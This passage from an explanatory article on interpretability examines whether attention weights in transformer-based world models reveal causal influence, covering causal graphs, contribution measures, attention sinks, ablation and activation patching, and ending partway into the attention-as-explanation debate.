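# Attention Weights and Causal Influence in Learned World Models

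## World models, attention weights and causal edges

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state of an environment from a record of past states and, usually, an action that an agent might take next. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the term in 2018 with a system that combined a world model, which learned a compressed representation of the environment, with a smaller controller network that chose the actions. People now use the term loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, lists latent dynamics models, video predictors and even the implicit predictions inside large control policies among its uses, then adopts a narrower definition in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise defines a world model by its function rather than its design, so the "state"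 may consist of pixels, learned features, objects or symbols.

During training, the network receives a stretch of recorded experience and predicts what came next, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. This procedure makes no explicit reference to causes. World models are appealing largely because the action in the input can be hypothetical. *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on their security, points out that predicting the result of an action does not require anyone to carry it out. For example, a robot can try a hundred pushes in the model and perform only the one with the best predicted result.

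Many recent world models are transformers, which work on tokens, vectors that stand for pieces of the input. These pieces can be square patches of an image, but objects are more useful for studying what affects what. So an encoder first turns each frame into slots, vectors meant to represent one object each. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used method for doing this. The method starts from random slot vectors and runs a few rounds (three in the paper's experiments) in which it divides each image feature among the slots. The shares of each feature add up to one, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The method then updates each slot using an average of the features, weighted by that slot's shares. It works best when a scene divides cleanly into discrete entities. Another survey, *World Models*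 (2026), lists that assumption among the limits of object-centric models, and it is a reasonable concern for smoke or water.

Each slot becomes a token, and the action can be another. For a robotic pushing task, *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) represents a frame with six tokens (four slots, the action, and the robot's sensed position), while a patch-based model uses 196.

Slot Attention's weights only assign parts of the image to objects. The weights that people read as causal edges come later, in the transformer that makes the prediction, which updates each object's token using the tokens of the others.

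### One attention step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, is the same whether the tokens stand for words or billiard balls. The following example uses one token for each of three balls, A, B and C, and follows the update of A.

The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of A's query with the key of every token, A's own included, and divides by the square root of d, the length of these vectors, because dot products of long vectors otherwise grow large. The results are the scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for A is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In symbols, for token i:

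sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose B has a score of 2, A has 1, and C has 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output for A is 0.67 times B's value vector, plus 0.24 times A's, plus 0.09 times C's.

A residual connection adds this output to the old vector for A, so A's earlier content passes through the layer whatever the attention weights are. A small feed-forward network then processes the result, and the next layer repeats the process with its own matrices. Each layer also runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Even the original transformer had eight heads in each of its encoder's six layers, so anyone referring to the attention weight from A to B would have to choose among 48 numbers.

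To turn these weights into a graph, a researcher picks a layer and a head (or averages over them), sets a threshold, and draws an arrow from token j to token i whenever i's attention weight on j exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the example has a single attention edge, from B to A. If B is rolling towards A at that moment, a researcher could easily read this edge as a sign that the network has detected that B is about to affect A.

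The temptation to read attention weights as causal influence dates back to the original transformer paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention could make models easier to interpret. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) turned this reading into a method for world models, using attention to find out which objects were interacting. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) is a later transformer whose sparse attention pattern is supposed to be the causal graph.

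In the transformer literature, "causal attention" only means that a token cannot draw on later tokens in the sequence. The network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. If B came later than A in the example, the mask would remove it, and the remaining scores of 1 and 0 would give weights of 0.73 for A and 0.27 for C. The mask is a rule about the order of computation, and it would hold just as well in a model trained on random noise. A single paper can use "causal" both in this sense and to refer to cause and effect. Nam and colleagues compare their Causal-JEPA, whose predictor has no such mask and attends in both directions, with a baseline that uses a "causal transformer" in the masking sense.

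### Causal graphs, global and local

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, and an arrow runs from each variable to those it may directly affect. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives each variable an equation that determines its value from its parents in the graph and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For a disease x and a symptom y, the equation might be y = βx + u, where u represents the background factors. This can be solved algebraically for x, as if the symptom caused the disease, so the arrow from x to y is needed to rule out that reading. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one.

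An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Observing a fever makes an infection more probable, but lowering the fever with a drug doesn't change the infection, because no arrow runs from fever to infection. The probability of infection given a normal temperature therefore differs from the probability of infection given do(normal temperature).

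The natural graph for a world model has two columns of nodes, one for the objects and actions at time t and one for the objects at time t + 1. Pitis and colleagues draw an arrow from object j at time t to object i at time t + 1 if there is at least one situation in which changing only j would change what i does next. This definition is sensible, but it can produce a graph with too many arrows to be useful. On a billiard table, any ball can hit any other in some situation, so the graph includes nearly every possible arrow.

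Their remedy is the local causal graph, which keeps only the arrows that are active in the present region of states. Lei and colleagues give the example of two billiard balls. While the balls are far apart, neither can affect the other's next position, so each ball has an arrow only to its own future. When they are about to collide, arrows appear from each ball to the other, and these disappear after the collision. *Causal Process Models* (2025) adds a third ball that is not involved in the collision and has only an arrow to itself throughout.

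The local graph for two distant balls shows no arrow between them, even though picking up ball 1 and putting it down against ball 2 is an intervention that could change where ball 2 goes. Pitis and colleagues therefore use the local graph only for interventions whose starting value and new value both lie inside the region where the graph holds. "Ball 1 has no influence on ball 2 right now" means that no intervention within that region would affect ball 2.

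The network computes its attention weights afresh for every input, so their pattern can change from frame to frame, as a local causal graph does. This similarity makes attention a plausible tool for finding causal edges, but it doesn't show that the two patterns coincide.

### From a large weight to an influence

Getting from an attention map to a causal claim takes four statements about a pair of tokens, i and j:

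1. Token i gives token j a large attention weight.
2. The model's prediction of i changes when token j changes (model dependence).
3. In the data, j improves the prediction of i, given the other variables available (predictive dependence).
4. Setting j by intervention in the world would change i (causal influence).

Inferring causes directly from an attention map means going from the first statement in this list to the last, even though none of the statements implies the next.

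A large weight does not guarantee model dependence, because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If the earlier weights of 0.67 for B, 0.24 for A and 0.09 for C are applied to values of 0.1, 1 and 5, the contributions are 0.07, 0.24 and 0.45, so C contributes the most despite having the smallest weight. Lei and colleagues point out that training does not force the token that matters to have the largest weight, since a network can predict well as long as that token's weight is above zero. They also note that information can travel from C to B in one layer and from B to A in the next, so A can depend on C without giving it any direct weight. Establishing model dependence requires changing the token and checking whether the prediction changes.

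If changing input token j changes the model's output, that is still only a fact about the network. Even before training, a transformer with random parameters will generally change its output when an input token changes. A trained one may rely on a coincidence, such as the striped ball going into the left pocket in most of the recorded games. Predictive dependence is a claim about the process that generated the data, so it needs separate evidence, at the very least that j lowers the error on recordings not used in training.

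The last step, from prediction to influence, is the hardest, and a better model does not make it easier. Suppose a camera records two sailing boats but not the wind. A gust tips the upwind boat first and reaches the other some seconds later, so the first boat's tilt helps predict the second's, in both old and new recordings. But holding the first boat upright with a rope would not stop the second from tipping, because the wind is a hidden common cause of both tilts. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) make the same point in *Causal Inference in Statistics* with ice cream sales and crime, which are correlated even though nobody expects an intervention on ice cream sales to reduce crime.

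In Pearl's equation y = βx + u, with both variables scaled to a variance of 1, suppose the unrecorded background factors behind x and y are correlated. The covariance of x and y in the data is then β plus the covariance of those factors, while the effect of setting x is β alone. If β is zero and the background covariance is 0.5, x accounts for a quarter of the variance of y, but setting x does not change y. When the background factors are uncorrelated, the regression recovers the effect, so inferring influence from prediction is sometimes sound. But assuming that unrecorded factors are uncorrelated is itself a causal assumption, and Pearl's general point is that the recorded variables cannot confirm such an assumption without an experiment or further causal assumptions.

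Researchers on world models disagree about how much this matters in practice. *WoW* (2025) claims that learning to predict the next state forces a model to learn the causal relationships that govern its environment. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) argues that accurate prediction does not in general imply that a model has recovered the underlying causal states. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly warns that, through passive prediction, a model can learn that two events tend to occur together without identifying what an intervention would do. The boat example seems to settle the general question in favour of the sceptics, because a model that predicted that footage as well as possible would have to use the upwind boat. The remaining question is which recordings and which kinds of action data would make the claim in *WoW* true.

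### Why the reading matters

Planning depends most directly on whether the world model has learned causal relationships. A planner feeds many candidate action sequences into the model and keeps the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, so the model has to predict the effect of an intervention, do(action), for each candidate. A model that has learned only correlations may predict these effects badly. If the goal is to tip the second boat, a planner using such a model could well push the first.

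Causal structure should also help when the environment changes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes sparse mechanism shift, the idea that small changes in the world tend to alter a few causal mechanisms and leave the others as they were. Lei and colleagues give the example of a driver who arrives in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. The cars' position relative to the edge of the road is different, but people still stop at red lights, so a model with the right structure would only have to relearn the position. Merely predictive arrows don't guarantee this. If the wind reverses, the second boat starts to predict the first, although neither boat has changed.

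Model dependence is enough for auditing. An inspector who asks whether a driving model brakes because of the pedestrian or the car in front wants to know what affects the model's output, whatever the causal relations on the street. Problems arise when a method's label overstates what it measures. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a planner that gives each object a "causality score" between 0 and 1 and uses the scores to steer attention. The name comes from an earlier system, and the paper says to interpret the scores as learned relevance weights, not as independently identified causal effects.

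## What an attention weight measures inside a model

Calling an attention weight a learned relevance weight is safer than calling it a causal effect, but it leaves open what kind of relevance the number measures. When someone says that a world model uses ball B to predict ball A, they could mean any of four quantities:

1. The weight is the share of attention that A gives B.
2. The contribution is that weight multiplied by B's transformed value vector, which is what the layer adds to A on B's account.
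3. The sensitivity is how much the output changes when B's input token changes slightly.
4. The effect of an ablation is how much the output changes when a researcher removes or replaces B, or a part of the network that handles B.

These quantities can rank the same tokens in different orders. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.67 for B, 0.24 for A and 0.09 for C. If the tokens have values of 0.1, 3 and 0, their contributions are about 0.07, 0.72 and 0, which add up to an output of 0.79. A's own token supplies over 90 per cent of the output, although B has almost three times its weight.

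Sensitivity is more complicated, because a change in an input token can reach the output by two routes. It changes the token's value, and it also changes the token's key, which alters its score and therefore all the weights. For a small change in B or C, the output changes by roughly

Δoutput ≈ wⱼ Δvⱼ + wⱼ (vⱼ − output) Δsⱼ

(Changing A would also change the query, which adds further terms.) If the scores stay fixed, only wⱼ Δvⱼ remains, so the weight is exactly the sensitivity of the output to the token's value. The Δsⱼ term is easy to overlook. C has a value of 0, so it adds nothing to the output directly. But if C moves and its score rises from 0 to 1, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the output falls from 0.79 to 0.69 because C takes attention away from A.

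There is also more than one way to ablate a token. A researcher can set its value to zero and leave the weights alone, or mask the token, in which case softmax shares out its weight among the others. The unmodified output is 0.79, and the two ablations change it as follows:

| Token | Weight | Contribution | Output with its value set to zero | Output with the token masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 2.19 |
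| A | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Masking B nearly triples the output, because removing B's large weight increases the weight on A, which has a large value. So B ranks first by weight and by masking, while A ranks first by contribution and by zeroing. All four answers are correct, but a reader needs to know which measure a paper used, and a paper that reports one answer simply as "what the model uses" leaves that out.

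Even a large contribution may carry no information about the scene. For example, we could add a fourth token, D, which represents the table and is the same in every recording. If D has a score of 2, like B's, and a value of 2, the weights become 0.40 for B, 0.15 for A, 0.05 for C and 0.40 for D. D now contributes 0.80, more than the three balls together, but its value contains no information about where the balls are. If D's weight is also steady, the network could drop the token and add a constant instead. If D's weight varies between frames, the variation comes from A's query and the scores of the other balls. Setting D's value to zero would still lower the output by 0.80, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model tracks the table.

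### Measuring contributions by vector length

In a real transformer the values are vectors, and each head's result passes through one more learned matrix, the output projection, before the layer adds it to the token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used the fact that these steps are linear to write the output of one head as

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

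where xⱼ is token j and f applies the value matrix and then the output projection. They proposed measuring the length of the vector wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) instead of the weight alone.

One study compared attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator, a token that only marks where a passage ends, and that changing this attention hardly affected the model's predictions. The separator's short vectors explain the small effect. Across the model's heads, the rank correlation between the separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the contribution stayed small. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for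 ordinary tokens.

The figure for ordinary tokens suggests that the weight is usually a noisy guide to contribution rather than a backwards one. The length of f(x) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average within a head, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times the shortest. The weight is therefore likely to be least reliable in models where some token acts like BERT's separator.

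Kobayashi and colleagues also tested attention weights and contribution lengths against reference word alignments. They trained a German-to-English translation model and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the longest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent using weights and 25.0 per cent using contributions. The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of measure. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5 per cent for weights and 60.4 per cent for contributions.

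Vector length doesn't account for direction. If B contributes 5 and C contributes −5, both contributions have the same length, but they cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that a later layer doesn't use. Length therefore measures how much a token adds to one head's output, but we need another test to find out whether the prediction depends on that addition.

### Different weights, same output

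We can't recover the weights in the example from the output alone. If the values stay at 0.1, 3 and 0 but the weights change to 0.37 for B, 0.25 for A and 0.38 for C, the output is 0.037 + 0.75 + 0, or 0.787, exactly what the original rounded weights give. Everything after this attention step would therefore proceed as before, even though C now has the largest weight and the attention edge from B to A has disappeared at a threshold of 0.5.

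Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever the sequence is long enough. If the rows of a matrix T are the transformed value vectors of n tokens, a row of weights w gives the output wT. If each head works with vectors of dimension d, T has rank at most d. Any vector z with zT = 0 can be added to w without changing the output. The entries of z must also add up to 0 so that the weights still add up to 1, which leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can move. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, which leaves one direction, and it leads from the original weights to the alternative ones.

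Brunner and colleagues removed the part of BERT's attention weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder effective attention. It was identical to the original weights on sequences shorter than 64 tokens, which is the dimension of BERT's heads. On longer sequences, the correlation between the two fell as length increased. The peak of attention to the separator in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. Some entries of effective attention can be negative, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

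There is some dispute about how far the proof reaches. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that it considers only the stage at which a head combines the values. The weights come from queries and keys, and the size of the key vectors also affects whether the weights are identifiable. One could object more simply that a trained network does compute one definite set of weights for each input. This is true, and the proof doesn't deny it. But if replacing 0.67 with 0.37 leaves every later step unchanged, then the difference between those weights cannot explain the prediction. (Other researchers have searched for such alternative weights in trained models, with much-debated results.)

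Whether a world model's attention weights are unique depends a lot on what its tokens are. Causal-JEPA uses six tokens per frame for robotic pushing. If its heads had the same dimension as BERT's, which is 64, the sequence could hold ten frames of history before exceeding that limit. A patch-based model with 196 tokens per frame exceeds it in a single frame. Slots therefore make the weights more likely to be unique, but they don't guarantee it, because at any sequence length, two slots with the same value vector could exchange weight without changing the output. Even a unique weight can be a bad measure of contribution.

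### What a token contains after several layers

By layer 5, each token's vector mixes information from different input tokens, even if an attention map of that layer labels its rows and columns "ball A" and "ball B". Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by computing how sensitive each token's vector at each layer was to every input token, then converting the sensitivities into shares. The median share of a token's own input was 30.6 per cent after one layer, 14.4 per cent after six, and 10.7 per cent after the last of the twelve. In the last two layers, another input had a larger share than the token's own in 30 per cent of cases.

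The tokens kept some of their identity. A linear map trained to recover the original input from the last layer's vectors picked out the correct token in the sentence 93 per cent of the time. A token in a late layer can therefore be identifiable as "ball A" even when it consists mostly of information about other balls.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer and accounting for the residual connection. They do this by replacing the matrix of weights W with

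0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, so that half of each token's total goes to itself.

Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices, layer by layer. Suppose B's attention weight on C is 0.6 in layer 1, and A's weight on B is 0.67 in layer 2. After halving, these become 0.30 and 0.335. Rollout assigns the path from C through B to A their product, about 0.10, and adds the products for all the other paths from C to A. Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from C to A. The path through B could carry 0.30, the smaller of its two capacities. Flow can't add up the capacities of the paths, because two paths may share a pipe.

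To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they checked whether attention ranked the words in the same order. For raw weights, the rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, near zero in the next three, and 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70.

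Rollout and flow therefore look much better than a raw attention map, at least for that model. The improvement almost vanished on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which was tested on judging the sentiment of sentences. In its last layer, the correlations with input sensitivity were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and they varied widely across the 100 examples.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises these experiments for lacking a measure of relevance independent of the network, and for comparing the methods only with raw attention. The missing comparison with other methods is a real gap. The lack of an independent measure seems less serious when the question is what the network depends on, because the network's own behaviour is then the right standard.

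Both methods also use only the weights, so in the example they would give B full credit for its weight of 0.67, whatever its value was. They assume an equal split between the residual connection and attention, although a layer may add a very short vector to a very long one. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of these simplifications and warn that both methods will favour the earliest tokens in models that hide later tokens.

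### Attention sinks

In many transformers, a few tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention from nearly all the others. BERT's separator token is one, and in vision transformers the sink may be an unremarkable patch of the image. One reason to expect sinks is that softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when it has nothing useful to add.

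*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) isolates this case in a small experiment that trains a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. For some tokens, the correct output was the token itself, which the residual connection already carries forward, so the attention branch should add almost nothing. For the other tokens, the correct output was zero, so the attention branch had to cancel what the residual connection carried. The first position held a fixed token that did not count towards the training error, and the head could use or ignore it.

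The trained head used the sink token selectively. Tokens that needed no update placed 99.29 per cent of their attention on it, while the others placed 1.22 per cent. Uniform attention would have given it about 3 per cent. The sink's transformed value vector had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens, so tokens that needed no update placed nearly all their attention on a token that added almost nothing to the head's output.

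There is a simple bound behind this. If a token receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector v satisfies

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

As the attention on the sink approaches 1 and the output approaches 0, the sink's value must therefore approach 0 too.

Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the trained head in several ways. Errors are mean squared errors on the task, and the last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output for tokens that needed no update.

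| Intervention on the sink | Error | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Use its value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.979 |
| Remove it and share out its attention | 0.144 | 0.500 |

The large error with an ordinary value shows that the attention can transmit information, but in normal use it transmits almost nothing because the value is almost zero. Removing the sink, like masking B in the example, does harm because its weight then passes to tokens with large values.

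Someone who read attention weights as causal influence would draw the strongest arrow from the attention sink exactly when no update was needed. A world model could easily do something similar. When a ball rolls alone across the table, the attention head updating it needs no information from the other balls and might give most of its attention to a slot with a small value vector, so the resulting edge would indicate that no interaction was taking place.

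In DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. Another group had value vectors of normal length and added much the same update to every token. Setting the value to zero made little difference for the short-vector sinks and a large difference for the long-vector ones. Replacing a long-vector sink's value with one taken from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. Much like token D, the table, these long-vector sinks contribute a good deal, but most of what they contribute is the same whatever the image shows.

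Changing the architecture can remove the empty sinks without making attention maps easy to read. When heads had a gate that let them suppress their output directly, the number of empty sinks detected fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but the number of sinks of the other kind rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

### Ablation, knockout and patching

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that layers with larger contributions to a model's output did not tend to have larger effects when changed. The study tested two reward models, which are networks that score answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. The final score is exactly the sum of one number from each attention or feed-forward layer, plus the contribution of the input and a constant. Nadaf computed these numbers, then swapped each layer's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the change in the score. The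 mean rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. The contributions do add up to the score, but changing one layer also changes what the later layers contribute.

A researcher has to intervene to find out what depends on what, and methods differ in what they change. Replacing an input token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, changes everything downstream of that token and tests the model's dependence on the input as a whole. Head ablation removes the output of one head for all tokens, so it shows whether the head matters but not which token's information the head carried.

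Attention knockout blocks one token from attending to another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this by setting the attention score between the two tokens to minus infinity in every head, which is also how the model hides later tokens from earlier ones. They used sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". The last position needs information from the rest of the sentence, and only attention moves information between positions. Blocking the last position from the subject ("Beats Music") in a band of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking it from the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the peak in earlier layers. The network apparently collects the relation ("is owned by")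 first and the subject afterwards.

An attention map could not have shown when that information was needed. But a knockout changes more than the connection it blocks. In the example, masking B raised A's weight from 0.24 to 0.73, which accounts for the large change in the output. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how language models choose between named options, argues for controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers. If blocking any connection in those layers does comparable damage, the knockout does not show that the connection under study is especially important.

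Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one that the same network computed on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting a chosen part of the activations with the saved values. If the answer moves towards the first landmark's city, Rome or Paris, that part carries information about the landmark.

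For the billiard table, the two inputs could be recordings that are identical except that B rolls towards A in one and away from A in the other. Patching B's token after the second layer would show whether the model's prediction for A depends on the information about B's direction in that token. It would not show how the model handles friction, because friction is the same in both recordings. Patching always traces the difference between two inputs, so what it can show depends on the choice of inputs.

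The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Putting activity from the altered input into the original run tests whether a part is necessary for the original behaviour, while putting original activity into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these tests can disagree. If a prediction needs two components, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component can produce the prediction alone, restoring one is enough, and damaging one has no effect.

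Another experiment by Fesser and colleagues shows that patching can reveal what a simple ablation misses. They trained a two-layer transformer to find one particular token in a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every token. Both layers gave that token over 90 per cent of their attention, and setting its value to zero in either layer ruined the output. The weights and the ablation therefore both suggested that both layers passed on the copied content. The researchers then replaced the token's value with the one from a different sequence. In the second layer, this changed the output to the other sequence's content, and the error measured against that content fell from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, the same replacement barely changed the output, and the error fell only to 1.87. The first layer was necessary, but the content reached the other tokens through the second layer.

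### How an ablation can mislead

Ablations can be implemented incorrectly. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an easy mistake in existing code. The output projection mixes the results of all the heads, so no slice of its output belongs to a single head. The code set a head-sized slice of that output to zero, and this was reported as removing one head.

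Huang compared the faulty method with a correct one, which zeroes the head before the projection, on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Across heads, the correlation between the effects from the two methods was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty results would not have looked strange on their own, because every ablation produced some effect and the heads could still be ranked.

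Accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying problems right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. The model scored 0 per cent on a set of addition problems, so no ablation could lower its score. Huang therefore used the log probability the model gave the correct answer, which can change in both situations. A planner's success rate has the same weakness, so the prediction error for each object is probably a better measure for a world model.

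The effect of removing a head needs a baseline, because removing almost anything from a network does some harm, and the five most harmful heads will look impressive in any ranking. Huang chose the five heads on one half of the data and measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, making that answer about a third less probable. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets matched by layer. None of the random sets reached the average for the chosen heads, so the effect is much larger than damaging an arbitrary head would produce.

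It was much less clear that these heads were specific to copying. Removing them also hurt the addition task, which a test of copying alone would have missed. There was only weak evidence that the difference between the two tasks was larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274).

Setting a vector to zero creates a separate problem. The vector may never have been zero during training, so the damage could come from giving the next layer an unusual input. Some researchers use the average activity over a dataset instead, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly better. They generally prefer patching in activity from another input because it tends to keep the network closer to its training conditions. Huang lists the use of zeros as one limitation of the GPT-2 experiment, which did not test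 the alternatives.

The errors described so far mostly overstate a part's importance, but ablation can also understate it when later layers compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that do little until another head fails and then perform its function. In one study they cite, the compensation offset about 70% of the original effect. At that rate, removing a head that raises the right answer's score by 1 would lower the score by only 0.3. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head did nothing in the intact network.

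Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare removing part of a network with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by a permanent lesion. In both brains and networks, the measured effect depends on both what the missing part did and how the rest of the system reacts. They therefore distinguish showing that a component is causally relevant from showing what role it plays. Establishing its role requires a specific hypothesis about what the component computes, and interventions whose results would differ if the hypothesis were false.

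### What a controlled ablation establishes

An ablation avoids all of these problems if it removes what it is meant to remove, uses a continuous measure, and has an effect that holds up on new data and exceeds that of matched controls. Huang's ablation of copying heads meets this standard, and Huang claims only that removing the heads has a reproducible effect on the task. Showing that their contribution is specific to copying would require more evidence, and explaining what they compute would require still more.

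All of these are claims about the network. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model trained on scientific data as a hypothesis about nature rather than a discovery, and they would test it with independent evidence, because the model may predict its data by a different process from the one that generated them.

Suppose a researcher trained a world model on the earlier footage of sailing boats, then replaced the upwind boat's token with one from another recording. The predictions for the second boat would worsen much more than if the researcher had replaced a passing gull's token. This would be good evidence that the model depends on the upwind boat's token to predict the second boat, but not that the upwind boat influences the second boat, because the experiment changed a vector inside the network, not the boats or the wind.

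## The dispute over attention as explanation

Finding out what a network depends on takes careful experiments, so it would be convenient if its attention weights already showed this. Between 2019 and 2022, natural language processing researchers argued about whether they do. Most of the evidence came from text classifiers with only one or two attention layers, built on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward. The results are therefore now mostly of historical interest, but the arguments still matter because anyone who reads an attention map as a causal graph has to take a position on them.

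### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. If a judge is given a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

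An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. An attention edge between two billiard balls about to collide is plausible to people who know the game, but that doesn't make it faithful.

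Nobody can look up a network's true reasoning and compare an explanation with it, so tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three of them behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

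The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness are rough guides at best. For example, two calculators can give the same answers even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up a table. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests somewhere, so they recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This seems right, and it makes the dispute easier to follow, because the two sides often disagreed about which assumption a test should use.

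### Jain and Wallace's two requirements

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for attention weights to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Different weights should also produce a different prediction, because otherwise they would explain the original prediction equally well.

Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions and produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer uses the attention weights to average these hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, sort news by topic, find diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions, and determine whether one sentence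 follows from another. For comparison, they also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

To test the first requirement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared the ranking with two others. The gradient ranking used how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so it leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. The leave-one-out ranking used how much the prediction changed when they deleted each word, which includes that effect.

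They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for some of the tasks. For tasks with two classes, it gives the figures for negative reviews, baseball and patients without diabetes.

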